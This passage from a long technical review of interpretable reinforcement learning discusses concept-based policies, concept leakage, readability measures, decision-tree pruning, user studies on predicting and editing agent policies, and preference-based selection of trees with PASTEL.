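2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy for the original states, whatever the starting state. If ε is zero, nothing is lost. Otherwise the bound is very loose. For the divisible-by-three concept it is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, but the largest actual loss is 0.9, and no policy in this task could lose more than 10.

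At γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000 times ε. Abel and colleagues note that it is meaningless once it reaches the highest value any policy could have, which is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. It reaches 100 at ε = 0.005, so the bound is informative only if the Q-values of merged states differ by less than 0.005 on a scale of 0 to 100.

The Q-distance between two states can also be large when merging them is harmless. Suppose one pole leans slightly to the right and another leans so far that it will probably fall. Their Q-values are far apart, but pushing right may be the best action in both states, and then a policy loses nothing by treating them alike. The abstraction error is therefore more useful for ranking concept sets than for predicting how much reward a policy will lose.

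### Letting an algorithm choose

Usually an expert picks some concepts, trains a policy, looks at the score and tries again. Raman and colleagues automate the choice with an algorithm called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS). It picks up to k concepts from a longer list of candidates, which a person or a language model has to supply:

1. Train an ordinary neural network on the task, record the states it visits and estimate their Q-values.
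2. Calculate the Q-distance for each pair of recorded states.
3. Find the k concepts that minimize the total Q-distance of all pairs left merged, while separating at least 75% of the pairs whose best actions differ. (If no set of concepts can do that, lower the 75% in steps of five points.)

In the four-state loop, parity merges two pairs of states, both with a Q-distance of 0, so its total is 0. The divisible-by-three concept merges three pairs, with a total of 1.9 + 1.9 + 0 = 3.8, so DRS picks parity.

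Raman and colleagues prove that a version of DRS finds the concept set with the smallest possible abstraction error. That version drops the 75% rule and must separate pairs in strict order, starting with the largest Q-distance. They left out the ordering in their experiments because it lowered the reward on CartPole, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

They tested it with six random seeds on each of five tasks: CartPole, a grid world with a key and a door (MiniGrid), the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes (Glucose). The candidate concepts were thresholds on named features, such as "ball velocity below −1", and each method could pick a quarter of them. The baselines picked concepts at random, chose those whose values varied most, or greedily chose those that best accounted for differences in Q-values.

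When the policy received the true value of each concept, DRS beat the best baseline by 159% on CartPole, 44% on Glucose, 28% on MiniGrid and 5% on Boxing. On MiniGrid, it consistently picked concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which the variance and greedy baselines left out. (The percentages compare scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so they depend on where zero lies. For Glucose, Raman and colleagues chose the scale after seeing how all the policies performed.)

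DRS did poorly only on Pong when it was given the true concept values. It did much better when neural networks predicted the concepts from images, and with these predictions it matched or beat the baselines on all four tasks tested.

The researchers also weakened the policies and predictors, then corrected a random half of the concepts. DRS again had the highest reward, by 87% on MiniGrid, 40% on CartPole, 4% on Pong and 0.5% on Boxing. However, it already led before the corrections. On CartPole, the corrections raised its reward by only 7%, so most of its lead there came from starting with better concepts.

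Like distillation, DRS needs a trained network before it can start. The network needn't be very good, at least on MiniGrid, where DRS found concepts that gave the best possible reward with a network trained for only 100,000 steps.

### Too few concepts, or inaccurate ones

On CartPole, policies with two concepts scored at most 38 out of 100, and policies whose concept predictors were 85% accurate scored at most 43. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, the score rose to 77. At 95% accuracy, policies scored 93 on MiniGrid but did not reach near-optimal scores on Pong or Glucose.

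The limit of 38 is surprising because the two-comparison CartPole tree also uses just two yes-or-no concepts and got a perfect score, so two concepts can be enough if their thresholds are right. DRS can only choose thresholds from its candidate list, which had just two for the angle and four for the angular velocity, so the limit may well be due to the thresholds available.

Raman and colleagues' DRS-log variant is for inaccurate predictors and assumes that their errors are random and independent. If a concept differs between two states and its predictor has accuracy δ, the predictions for those states differ when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability δ² + (1 − δ)². At 85% accuracy, this is about 0.75. With two such concepts, the probability that at least one has different predictions for the two states is about 0.94, so DRS-log may select overlapping concepts to guard against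 prediction errors.

No selection of concepts can guard against errors that an adversary chooses. Raman and colleagues prove this by taking the two states with the largest Q-distance and, in one of them, flipping every concept they differ on. The two states then look identical, although each predictor is wrong in at most one state. In the four-state loop, if state 1 is misread as even, the parity concept groups states 1, 2 and 4 together, just as the divisible-by-three concept does, and the best average falls from 9.5 to 9.07. The lemma concerns the abstraction error, though, and an error in a state the agent rarely visits may reduce reward very little.

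### The cost of labels

A concept predictor needs labelled images, and the standard way to train one in reinforcement learning needs labels for every state the agent visits during training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method used between 1 and 15 million labels per task. A simulator can generate them automatically, but a person would have to label camera images by hand.

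Their algorithm, also called LICORICE, uses only a few hundred or a few thousand labels, spread over several rounds. In each round, the current policy acts and the system keeps a small random sample of the states it visits, because consecutive frames are almost identical. The system then requests labels for the sampled states on which several concept predictors, trained separately on the existing labels, disagree most, since those labels are likely to be the most informative. Finally, it trains the main predictor on all the labels, freezes it, and trains the policy on its outputs. The next round starts from the improved policy, which reaches states that the old one did not.

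The table compares LICORICE with the standard method and with the best of three simpler ways to use the same budget. Reward is shown as a percentage of the reward of a policy trained on the true concepts. In the last column, the labels come from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, instead of the simulator.

| Task | Labels, standard method | Labels, LICORICE | Reward, LICORICE | Reward, best simple method | Reward, LICORICE with GPT-4o labels |
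|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images | 4 million | 500 | 100% | 36% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 4 million | 300 | 99% | 89% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 1 million | 300 | 99% | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | 96% | 22% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | 100% | 98% | 13% |

The most important part of the algorithm varies by task. Reward fell to 53% on CartPole with a single round instead of several, to 78% on DoorKey without the random sampling of states, and to 58% on DynamicObstacles without the requests based on disagreement.

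GPT-4o did worst on CartPole, partly because velocity is hard to judge from still frames. Its mean squared error for angular velocity was 0.63, so it was typically off by about 0.8. This matters because the two-comparison tree depends on whether the velocity is above −0.30. For pole angle, GPT-4o's mean squared error was 0.01, so it was typically off by about 0.1 radians, and the episode ends at 0.21. Newer models may well do better. *ConceptTree* (2026) uses a language model to propose the concepts for a robot arm's task and a vision-language model such as GPT-5.1 to label them, without human labels.

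### When a name misleads

A policy can earn a high reward even if its concepts are often wrong. On Pong, one of the simple methods used its whole budget on the first 5,000 states and still earned 98% of the best reward, although its predictor got 54% of the concept values wrong. Many of these errors may be harmless, since Pong's concepts take hundreds of values and a prediction counts as wrong unless it is exact. But a high reward doesn't prove that a number labelled "ball position" is the ball's position.

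A subtler problem is concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name does not mention. Suppose the concept is "the pole leans right", and the predictor outputs a probability of 0.55 when the pole barely leans and 0.99 when it leans far. The policy can then use the probability to respond to how far the pole leans, although the name mentions only the direction. A user who reads "leans right: yes" in both cases can't see why the policy acts differently. If an operator corrects a misread value to 1, the policy will respond as if the pole were leaning as far as possible.

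Leakage might explain the Pong exception. Raman and colleagues gave the policy their predictors' raw scores without rounding them to yes or no, so a policy with predicted concepts may have had more information than one with the true values. They suggest instead that the concepts DRS chose make better use of uncertainty. Rerunning Pong with rounded scores would help decide between the two explanations.

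*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes leaked information about other concepts from leaked information about the task. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as a model's accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. If that predictor would reach 80% and the model reaches 85%, the extra five points must come from information that the named concepts don't contain.

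The clearest evidence comes from classification, where a model predicts a label instead of choosing actions. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures of two types of fictional robot that differ in their body parts. When the concepts came from the true rule, correcting all the predicted concepts raised a standard concept model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had labelled the concepts automatically, the same correction lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

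To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's predictions to yes or no. This changed no answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model must have relied on the exact scores.

One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the policy reads it. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that draws yes or no at random according to the predicted probability. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls such rounding an ad hoc way to restrict information. Rounding can also hurt performance if the concepts leave out something the task requires.

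Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage, arguing that real concept sets are almost always incomplete. In his tests on bird photographs, models that limit leakage lost more accuracy than those that allow it as concepts were removed. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when people correct its concepts. He adds that users can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of any model with incomplete concepts, leaky or not. This point seems weaker for policies. A small tree over rounded concepts may choose a poor action because a concept is missing, but anyone can still see which concepts led to that action, which they couldn't do if the scores leaked.

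### Channels around the concepts

Some designs deliberately let information bypass the concepts. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams of robots to play tag using policies built on concepts such as which opponent to chase and whether it is within range. In one version, the policy also reads a residual channel, a set of numbers that the network learns for itself. The channel makes up for missing concepts, but an operator can't correct its numbers because they have no names. The researchers conjecture that a larger channel makes the policy less interpretable and corrections less effective, but they left a full test to later work.

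A residual channel can even make a correction harmful. Suppose a predictor sometimes misreads which way the pole leans, and the residual channel learns to flag the images where this happens. The policy learns to reverse the predicted direction whenever it gets the flag. If an operator then corrects a misreading, the flag is still on, so the policy reverses the correct value and pushes the wrong way.

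Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that the harm from such corrections has no upper limit, even when leakage nearly meets two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had proposed for it to be benign. One condition is that information about each concept stays in that concept's own value, and the proof allows this to hold exactly. The other is that the residual channel holds all the task information that the concepts lack, and the proof allows this to hold as closely as one likes.

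Several remedies change how the model trains:

- Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues remove correlations between the residual channel and the concepts, although this can leave more complicated relationships in place. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compare three ways of separating the two in image and medical data.
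- Espinosa Zarlenga trains the model to perform well when all its concepts have their true values. Verghese and colleagues found that this reduces the harm from correcting every concept but doesn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only some, which is what a busy operator would do. They add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse. The two together greatly reduced both the frequency and the size of the harm from partial corrections.
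- Hoffmann and colleagues model how concepts vary together, so that correcting one also updates the others. On bird photographs, the only data they tested, this made corrections more effective.

Except for the tag game, all this evidence on remedies comes from classification tasks. An agent's action also affects which states it meets next, so a harmful correction could do further damage in later steps.

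Without a residual channel, corrections seem to work as intended. When Ye and colleagues added noise to LICORICE's concepts on four tasks, the reward fell sharply, then recovered as they restored more of the true values. In DoorKey, correcting only whether the door was open could change the agent's action. But the true values came from the simulator, and a person would struggle to supply them at every step.

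### Inputs the predictor has never seen

A predictor can also fail when conditions change. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues trained their tag policies in simulation and ran them on real robots without further training. The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones. Tagged robots vanish in the simulation, but the real ones stayed in the way for a while as they drove off. Concept errors were especially common on the real robots, and overwriting the wrong values helped.

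Overwriting concept values doesn't help if no concept describes what is new in a situation. In one of Skirzyński and colleagues' tests, the concepts covered only the six types of robot foot that appeared in training, and 40% of the test robots had other types. Even with every concept corrected, the model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Three designs that also used other information from the image did not beat an ordinary opaque network. In one of them, that information included the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a model trained on the familiar types couldn't use.

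Average accuracy can be high even when the concept that matters most is often wrong. In the same benchmark, a simulated expert and a language model each corrected concepts with about 80% accuracy, but the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, compared with only 11% for the language model's. Most of the language model's errors were about whether the robot had knees, which was also the concept that most often needed correcting.

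## Can people read and correct these policies, and what does readability cost?

Testing whether people can read a policy takes time, money and volunteers, so most researchers use a simpler measure, usually the number of nodes in a tree. But we can't use node counts to judge whether a tree is easier to read than an equation, which has no nodes.

### Measuring readability without people

Kohler and colleagues, who distilled networks into about 40,000 small policies, propose two measures of readability that work for any type of policy. The time a computer needs to choose one action stands in for the effort of working through one decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it. These measures correspond to the two senses of simulatability that Lipton distinguished for decision trees.

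Before measuring anything, the researchers rewrite each policy as plain Python code that does one operation after another, because a call to a software library can hide any amount of arithmetic. Their example is a policy for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. Written out, the policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

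```
push left  =  0.969 * position - 30.830 * velocity + 0.575
no push    = -0.205 * position + 22.592 * velocity - 0.630
push right = -0.763 * position +  8.237 * velocity + 0.054
```

If the car is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, and rolling right at 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If the car is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the policy pushes left. At this position, the policy pushes the car the way it is already going. Without the rewriting, policies of the same type got almost identical measurements even when their parameter counts differed greatly.

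The same policies can rank differently on speed and size. Trees chose actions faster than neural networks because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

No type of policy did best on every task. Small networks tended to earn the most reward on classic control tasks, while trees tended to earn the most on Atari games with object features. The best compromise between reward and simplicity was a network on Lunar Lander and a tree on Pong. Only the simpler policies solved Pong, perhaps because they lack the capacity to copy the expert's quirks.

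The number of state features mattered a great deal. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 state features, and HalfCheetah, which has 17. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict their measurements from facts about each task, the number of state features received 81% of the weight in predicting decision time and 36% in predicting policy size. The Seaquest result doesn't rule out a readable solution, since they fitted only small policies and ran each distillation algorithm five times per Atari game.

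They also timed software that proves facts about what a policy can do. The time fell exponentially as the networks became simpler. They ran this test only on networks, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable.

Kohler and colleagues defend their measures by noting that they agree with older user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations. This is fairly weak support, because neither measure depends on whether the features mean anything to the reader. Renaming "pole angle" to "s[2]" leaves the decision time unchanged and shortens the code, so the policy would be rated slightly more interpretable.

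### The price in reward

Whether a readable policy "solves" a task depends on the reward threshold researchers choose. Kohler and colleagues counted HalfCheetah as solved at a reward of 3,000. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled a network that scored 8,898 on the same task into a tree that scored 5,023. The tree is well above the 3,000 threshold, but its reward is over 40% lower than the network's.

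Their trees could have up to 1,024 leaves, far too many to read, so the losses in the table occurred before any attempt to make the trees small.

| Task | Network | Distilled tree, before pruning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On simple tasks, the tree performs almost as well as its teacher network, and on Lunar Lander it performed better. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the Lunar Lander teacher may have overfitted. On the two running robots at the bottom of the table, the tree performs much worse than its teacher.

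They then cut the trees down in several ways. The method that worked best on most tasks runs the policy, counts how often the agent visits each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and keeps the change only if the reward has not dropped too far. Suppose the original tree scores 500, each removal may lower the score by at most 5% of that, and the score may never fall below 80% of it. If the current tree scores 490, the next one must score at least 465, and no tree may score below 400. Some rarely visited nodes are essential, such as those that rescue a falling pole, so when a batch fails the test, the method splits it in half and tries again until it has isolated the nodes that matter.

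For most tasks, the reward held up fairly well as the tree shrank, then dropped sharply below a certain size. The pattern was less regular in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where the full tree of 1,024 leaves scored 237, a tree with 116 leaves scored 138, and one with 32 leaves scored 206. Some of this is probably noise, since scores varied by about 100 points between episodes and the neighbouring trees with 33 and 31 leaves scored 194 and 168. Still, the tree with 32 leaves did about as well as trees several times its size.

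On CartPole, the last pruning step cut the tree from eight leaves to six without reducing reward. The two-comparison CartPole tree has only three leaves and also gets a perfect score, so pruning a copy of a network doesn't always produce the simplest good policy. Ringer and Tokic ran no tests with people, and they acknowledge that leaf count may be a poor guide to readability, since a larger tree with clear features can be easier to follow than a smaller one with unclear features.

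In *There is no accuracy-interpretability tradeoff in reinforcement learning for mazes* (2022), Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin prove that a maze in continuous space always has an optimal policy in the form of a small oblique tree, so using a compact tree need not reduce performance on these tasks. At each node, an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of features, rather than a single feature, with a threshold. Kohler and colleagues object that nobody has established that people can read such trees. In a flat maze they probably can, because the features are two coordinates, and a comparison such as "x + 2y > 3" tests which side of a slanted line the agent is on. A weighted sum of eight features can't be pictured this way. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a training algorithm will find the small tree.

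### Predicting what the agent will do

The largest experiment with people is in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022). Its 231 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, predicted what a simulated car would do on a three-lane highway. Two later papers report the same experiment with the same figures, so all three count as one piece of evidence: *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) and *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024).

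Each participant watched a one-minute video of the car, then four clips of eight seconds. After each clip they chose the car's next moves from five options and rated their confidence. They then answered the same four questions again, this time with a description of the car's policy in front of them. The description took one of four forms, assigned at random:

- a decision tree, three comparisons deep
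- a paragraph of text generated from the tree
- a simplified version of that text, with indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

All four formats contained the same information, so any difference between the groups comes from the format. Participants given the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than those given the simplified text (standard error 0.37), and 1.1 more than those given the basic text (standard error 0.35).

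The researchers also calculated a score that accounts for confidence. A correct answer adds the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and a wrong answer subtracts it. The score is the total with the description minus the total without it, so it ranges from −8 to 8. For example, a participant who first gets two answers right and two wrong, all at confidence 0.6, has a total of 0. If they then get three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4 with the description, their new total is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0, which is also their score. Compared with the simplified text, the tree raised this score by 2.5 and the program by 1.4. Everyone saw the same clips twice, so some of the improvement may come from practice, but practice would help all four groups equally.

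Participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, although they predicted worse with it. They didn't find it easier to use than the tree, but they found the tree and both texts easier to use than the program, which one participant without much programming experience called "functionally useless".

Tambwekar and colleagues also report that people with little computer science experience had better prediction scores with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. But only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, and if the other 185 had done better with text, the tree could hardly have won overall by so much. The 2024 paper says that beginners' "relative" scores improved, which suggests that the tree's lead was smaller among them but may not have reversed.

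The policy in the experiment came from a collection of 200 that people had written by hand, and a tree produced by reinforcement learning may follow a less natural logic. No group worked with an opaque policy, so we can learn from the results how best to present a readable policy, but not how much better it is than an opaque one.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, gave 50 participants a decision tree distilled from a network that plays the Atari game MsPacman and asked which action the tree would choose in each of four game states. They recorded accuracy, time and a trust rating. They take the results as evidence that people can understand the policy.

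But the features in this tree have no names. A neural network compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree compares those with thresholds. One question in the human study gives feature 2 as 6,187.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 12 as 6,892.5. These values fit a tree in an earlier paper, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), but not the MsPacman tree printed in *ReShap*, whose worked example uses other features, with thresholds of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08. The human study was therefore probably carried over from the earlier paper.

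The question is easy to answer with the earlier tree. Feature 12 is below 14,173.3, feature 4 is below 2,304.7 and feature 2 is below 6,694.6, which leads to action 7. A participant can answer correctly without knowing what the three features measure or where the ghosts are, so high accuracy on this task wouldn't show understanding. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack meaning and hope to replace them with meaningful ones.

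*ReShap* prints its trees only to a depth of three so that readers can follow them, but the rewards it reports are for the full trees. On MsPacman, the full tree matched the network's reward almost exactly, but readers of the printed version see only part of that policy.

### Correcting a teammate

Being able to predict a policy doesn't necessarily mean being able to improve it. Roth and colleagues imagined a robot's owner opening its settings and changing a branch. The closest real test is *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), in which people could edit an AI teammate's policy between games.

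The game is a version of Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soups. Paleja and colleagues first show why someone might want to edit an AI teammate. In one kitchen, the cooks can avoid long walks by passing ingredients across a central counter. When a person tried this with an agent from earlier research, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining game and the team scored nothing. The person had no way to tell the agent to adapt. When the person gave up and adopted the agent's approach, with each cook working alone, the team scored 40.

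The editable teammate is a decision tree that reads 13 yes-or-no features, such as what each cook is holding and whether a pot is ready. Its actions are whole tasks, like fetching an onion, and a separate path planner handles movement. The researchers trained trees with 256 leaves directly from reward, because small trees were harder to train, and then removed every branch that no state could reach. This kept the policy the same but left only two leaves for one kitchen and three for the other. Each leaf gives a probability for each action, so a user who follows the tree correctly learns how likely each action is, but not always which one comes next. Trees with a single fixed action per leaf didn't learn to play as well.

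Fifty people took part, ten in each of five groups:

| Teammate | Could the person see its policy? | What changed between games? |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | Yes | The person could edit the tree |
| Self-adjusting tree | Yes | The AI trained for five minutes on a model of the person's play |
| Visible tree | Yes | Nothing |
| Hidden tree | No | Nothing |
| Neural network | No | Nothing |

Everyone played four games in each of two kitchens, in random order, aiming for the highest score in the last game. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, and they have to pass items across it. In Optional Collaboration, they can work separately, but sharing ingredients lets them make soups that mix onions and tomatoes, which are worth more. The people with the editable tree could add and remove comparisons, choose different features, and change the actions and their probabilities. Their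 tree could have up to 16 leaves, and they could take as long as they liked.

The hidden tree was the same policy as the visible one, so comparing those two groups isolates the effect of seeing it. Paleja and colleagues found no objective benefit. This may partly be because a tree with two leaves tests only one condition, and a person might work out much of its behaviour from a game or two. With ten people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

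Editing helped only in Optional Collaboration. In the last game of that setting, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than people who could only look at it. Their scores also improved significantly over the four games, as did those of people with the self-adjusting tree. In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly, and people who could edit the tree did no better than those who could only look at it.

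In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the group with the opaque neural-network teammate did significantly better in the last game than the group with the editable tree. In Optional Collaboration, the difference between the two groups was not significant, but with only ten people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

However, the network was already the stronger player in simulation, where Paleja and colleagues had trained it with 96 different partners. With the simulated partners from training, the trees averaged 315 points in Forced Coordination and 171 in Optional Collaboration, compared with 403 and 295 for the networks. People who edited a tree therefore started with a teammate that scored about 22% lower in the first kitchen and 42% lower in the second. The study can't separate the value of editing from the weakness of the original tree, because its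 tree and network didn't start out equally good.

Oddly, editing helped in Optional Collaboration, the kitchen where the tree had the larger handicap, possibly because a poor policy leaves more obvious things to fix. Training had also missed a good strategy there. A pair of simple hand-written programs that share ingredients scored 408, while a pair that work separately scored 306, close to the trained network's 295. A person who saw the value of mixed soups could in principle write the sharing strategy into the tree, but nobody in any of the groups came near 408.

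Paleja and colleagues see a trade-off between opaque policies, which are easier to train and produced better teams, and readable ones, which let a team develop by changing the policy as it goes. They conclude that readable policies first need a stronger starting point and that the editing tool needs work. Participants gave the tool an average usability score of 58 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 28, so some found it good and others very poor. People who already knew decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration and scored higher in its last game. Most participants were engineering students, and a less technical group might have benefited less from editing. For people who don't know decision trees, the researchers suggest instructions in ordinary language.

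### What more games might change

Four games may be too few to learn how to edit a teammate. In Forced Coordination, the scores of people who edited fell after the first game and rose again by the last. Several of them outscored everyone in the neural network's group in the third or fourth game, even though the editing group did worse overall. Paleja and colleagues compare this with the psychologist Bruce Tuckman's theory that human teams often perform worse while members work out their roles, then recover once they settle on a way of working. They suggest the teams were just reaching that point when the experiment ended.

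Another explanation is that participants knew from the instructions that only the last game counted, so they had good reason to try risky edits in the earlier games and keep whatever worked. In that case, experimenting caused the dip, and the scores might level off soon after the fourth game instead of continuing to rise. The improvement in Forced Coordination was not statistically significant either, so there may be no real trend.

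A longer experiment, run until the scores stopped changing, could tell these possibilities apart. The network in this study never changed, so a tree that a person kept improving might eventually outscore it. But the network might also stay ahead, because people get better at working with a fixed teammate, and a network could train further on their games, as the self-adjusting tree did.

Paleja and colleagues also propose giving people more help with each edit, with software that could point out a contradiction in the new tree or simulate a game with it before the person plays one. In their study, people learned whether an edit was good only by playing the next game, and each person could edit only three times in each kitchen. Such help would matter more in complicated tasks, where the tree would be larger and the effects of a change harder to foresee.

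### Trusting the agent and noticing its mistakes

None of these experiments shows that people trust a policy more because they can read it. In the driving study, the format of the description had no significant effect on trust. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that a short simulation with nothing at stake may not have engaged people's trust. *ReShap* collected trust ratings for its tree but had no comparison group that rated a policy people couldn't read.

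In the cooking study, people seem to have trusted more skilled teammates more. In Optional Collaboration, they trusted the neural network more than either the hidden tree or the self-adjusting tree, even though they could read the self-adjusting tree. People who could edit their teammate found working with it more fluent than people with the hidden tree did, and they rated it about as highly as others rated the stronger network. Paleja and colleagues think this deserves further study, because people may rate a less skilled teammate as highly as a more skilled one if they have some control over it.

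A single good or bad outcome can also sway people. In the driving study, half of the participants saw an introductory video in which the car reached the finish line, and half saw one in which it crashed under the same policy. Those who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude afterwards, though they predicted the car's actions just as well. The video seemed to affect trust too, but Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no firm conclusion because the data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test.

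More trust isn't always better, because people need to rely on a system when it is right and catch it when it is wrong. The best-known test of this used a model that estimates prices rather than an agent. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Some could see how the model weighted each feature, and others saw only its output. The model used either two features or eight, and gave the same predictions in every version.

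People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output better, which fits the driving study, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who could see the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

Unlike a price model, an agent's policy produces behaviour that people can watch. In the cooking study, participants played a full game before each chance to edit, so they could spot a fault in their teammate's behaviour and then look for its cause in the tree. The apartment experiments give some reason to doubt that they would have found the same faults by reading the tree alone.

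## How can a system learn which whole policy a user prefers?

In the cooking study, people improved a teammate by editing its decision tree, and those already familiar with decision trees gained the most. Choosing which of two finished policies you prefer takes less skill. From enough of these choices, a system can estimate how much a user cares about each policy attribute and build a policy to match.

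Milani and colleagues designed such a system for decision trees, called PASTEL (Preference Aligned Selection of Trees via Evolutionary Learning). They describe it as the first algorithm to use preference feedback while training a readable policy, rather than collecting it afterward.

### Preferences that no per-step reward can express

An ordinary agent receives a reward at each step that depends only on the state and the action. Suppose we change the two-comparison CartPole tree so that, just before one of its "push left" leaves, it checks whether the cart is right of centre, then pushes left either way. The new tree is larger and reads cart position, but it takes the same action as the old tree in every state, so any such reward gives both trees the same total. A user who wants few nodes, or a tree that never reads cart position, can't express that preference through this kind of reward.

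Fairness is a less obvious case because it does concern the policy's behavior. Suppose a lender wants to treat two groups of applicants alike, and would accept either approving both or rejecting both. Say approving someone from group 1 earns 2 points, approving someone from group 2 loses 1 point, and rejecting anyone earns nothing.

| Policy | Reward for one applicant from each group |
|---|---|
| Approve both groups | 2 − 1 = 1 |
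| Reject both groups | 0 |
| Approve only group 1 | 2 |
| Approve only group 2 | −1 |

The rewards of the two equal-treatment policies add up to 1, as do those of the two unequal ones. The two sums would be equal whatever reward each decision had, because each pair of policies contains the same four decisions. So no choice of rewards can make both equal-treatment policies better than both unequal ones.

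Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example that becomes the lender's problem if we swap the names of the two actions in one state. In another, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then keep moving in that direction. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets fitted no reward.

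The lender has this difficulty because they accept more than one policy. If "approve both" were the only acceptable policy, a reward of one point per approval would be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any single policy with a fixed action in each state, some reward makes it optimal. But a user who can already specify the right policy doesn't need a system to elicit their preferences.

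Skalse and Abate's main result concerns users with several objectives, each with its own reward. They prove that one combined per-step reward can reproduce such a user's ranking of policies only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of the objectives. Except in degenerate cases, a combined reward therefore can't represent a rule like "be as fast as possible, provided that safety reaches a certain level".

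PASTEL also ranks policies by a weighted sum of attributes. If every attribute were a total of per-step rewards, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm could find the top-ranked policy once PASTEL had learned the weights. PASTEL can express more than an ordinary reward only because it also accepts attributes, such as depth, that are not totals of per-step rewards.

### From trees to questions

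PASTEL describes each tree by a list of numbers, f, one per attribute. For CartPole, the attributes are the tree's reward (0 to 500), its depth (0 to 10), its number of leaves (1 to 1,024) and whether it uses a particular state feature. PotholeWorld, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* defines it, has only one state feature, the position along the road. Its fourth attribute is therefore whether the tree ever takes a particular action. The user's utility for a tree is again a weighted sum of the attributes, θ · f, where θ is the list of preference weights.

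PASTEL starts with several different guesses at these weights (three in the experiments) and a pool of trees from VIPER, which it runs with various depth limits to get a varied pool. It then repeats four steps until it has used up its questions:

1. Set aside every tree that is worse than some other tree all round.
2. Pick two of the remaining trees and ask the user which is better.
3. Adjust each guess in light of the answer.
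4. For each guess, evolve new trees that score well under it, and add them to the pool.

At the end, each guess votes for the tree it scores highest, and PASTEL recommends the winner.

Three example trees show what the first step does. Each is scored from 0 to 1 on reward and on shallowness, and higher is better. Tree A scores (0.9, 0.2), tree B scores (0.7, 0.9) and tree C scores (0.6, 0.8). B beats C on both attributes, so anyone who values them would choose B, and the system would learn nothing from the choice about how that person trades one against the other. B dominates C, which means it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The trees that no other tree dominates form the Pareto frontier. A and B are both on it, because A has more reward and B is shallower.

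The filter works only if the designer knows which direction is better for each attribute. That is clear for reward but not for "reads cart position". A user who plans to start the cart near the edge may want a tree that reads its position, while another may prefer one that doesn't. If the designer guesses wrong, the filter could remove the tree the user would have liked best.

### What one answer changes

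Suppose the user has compared A with B. PASTEL updates each guess with the rule

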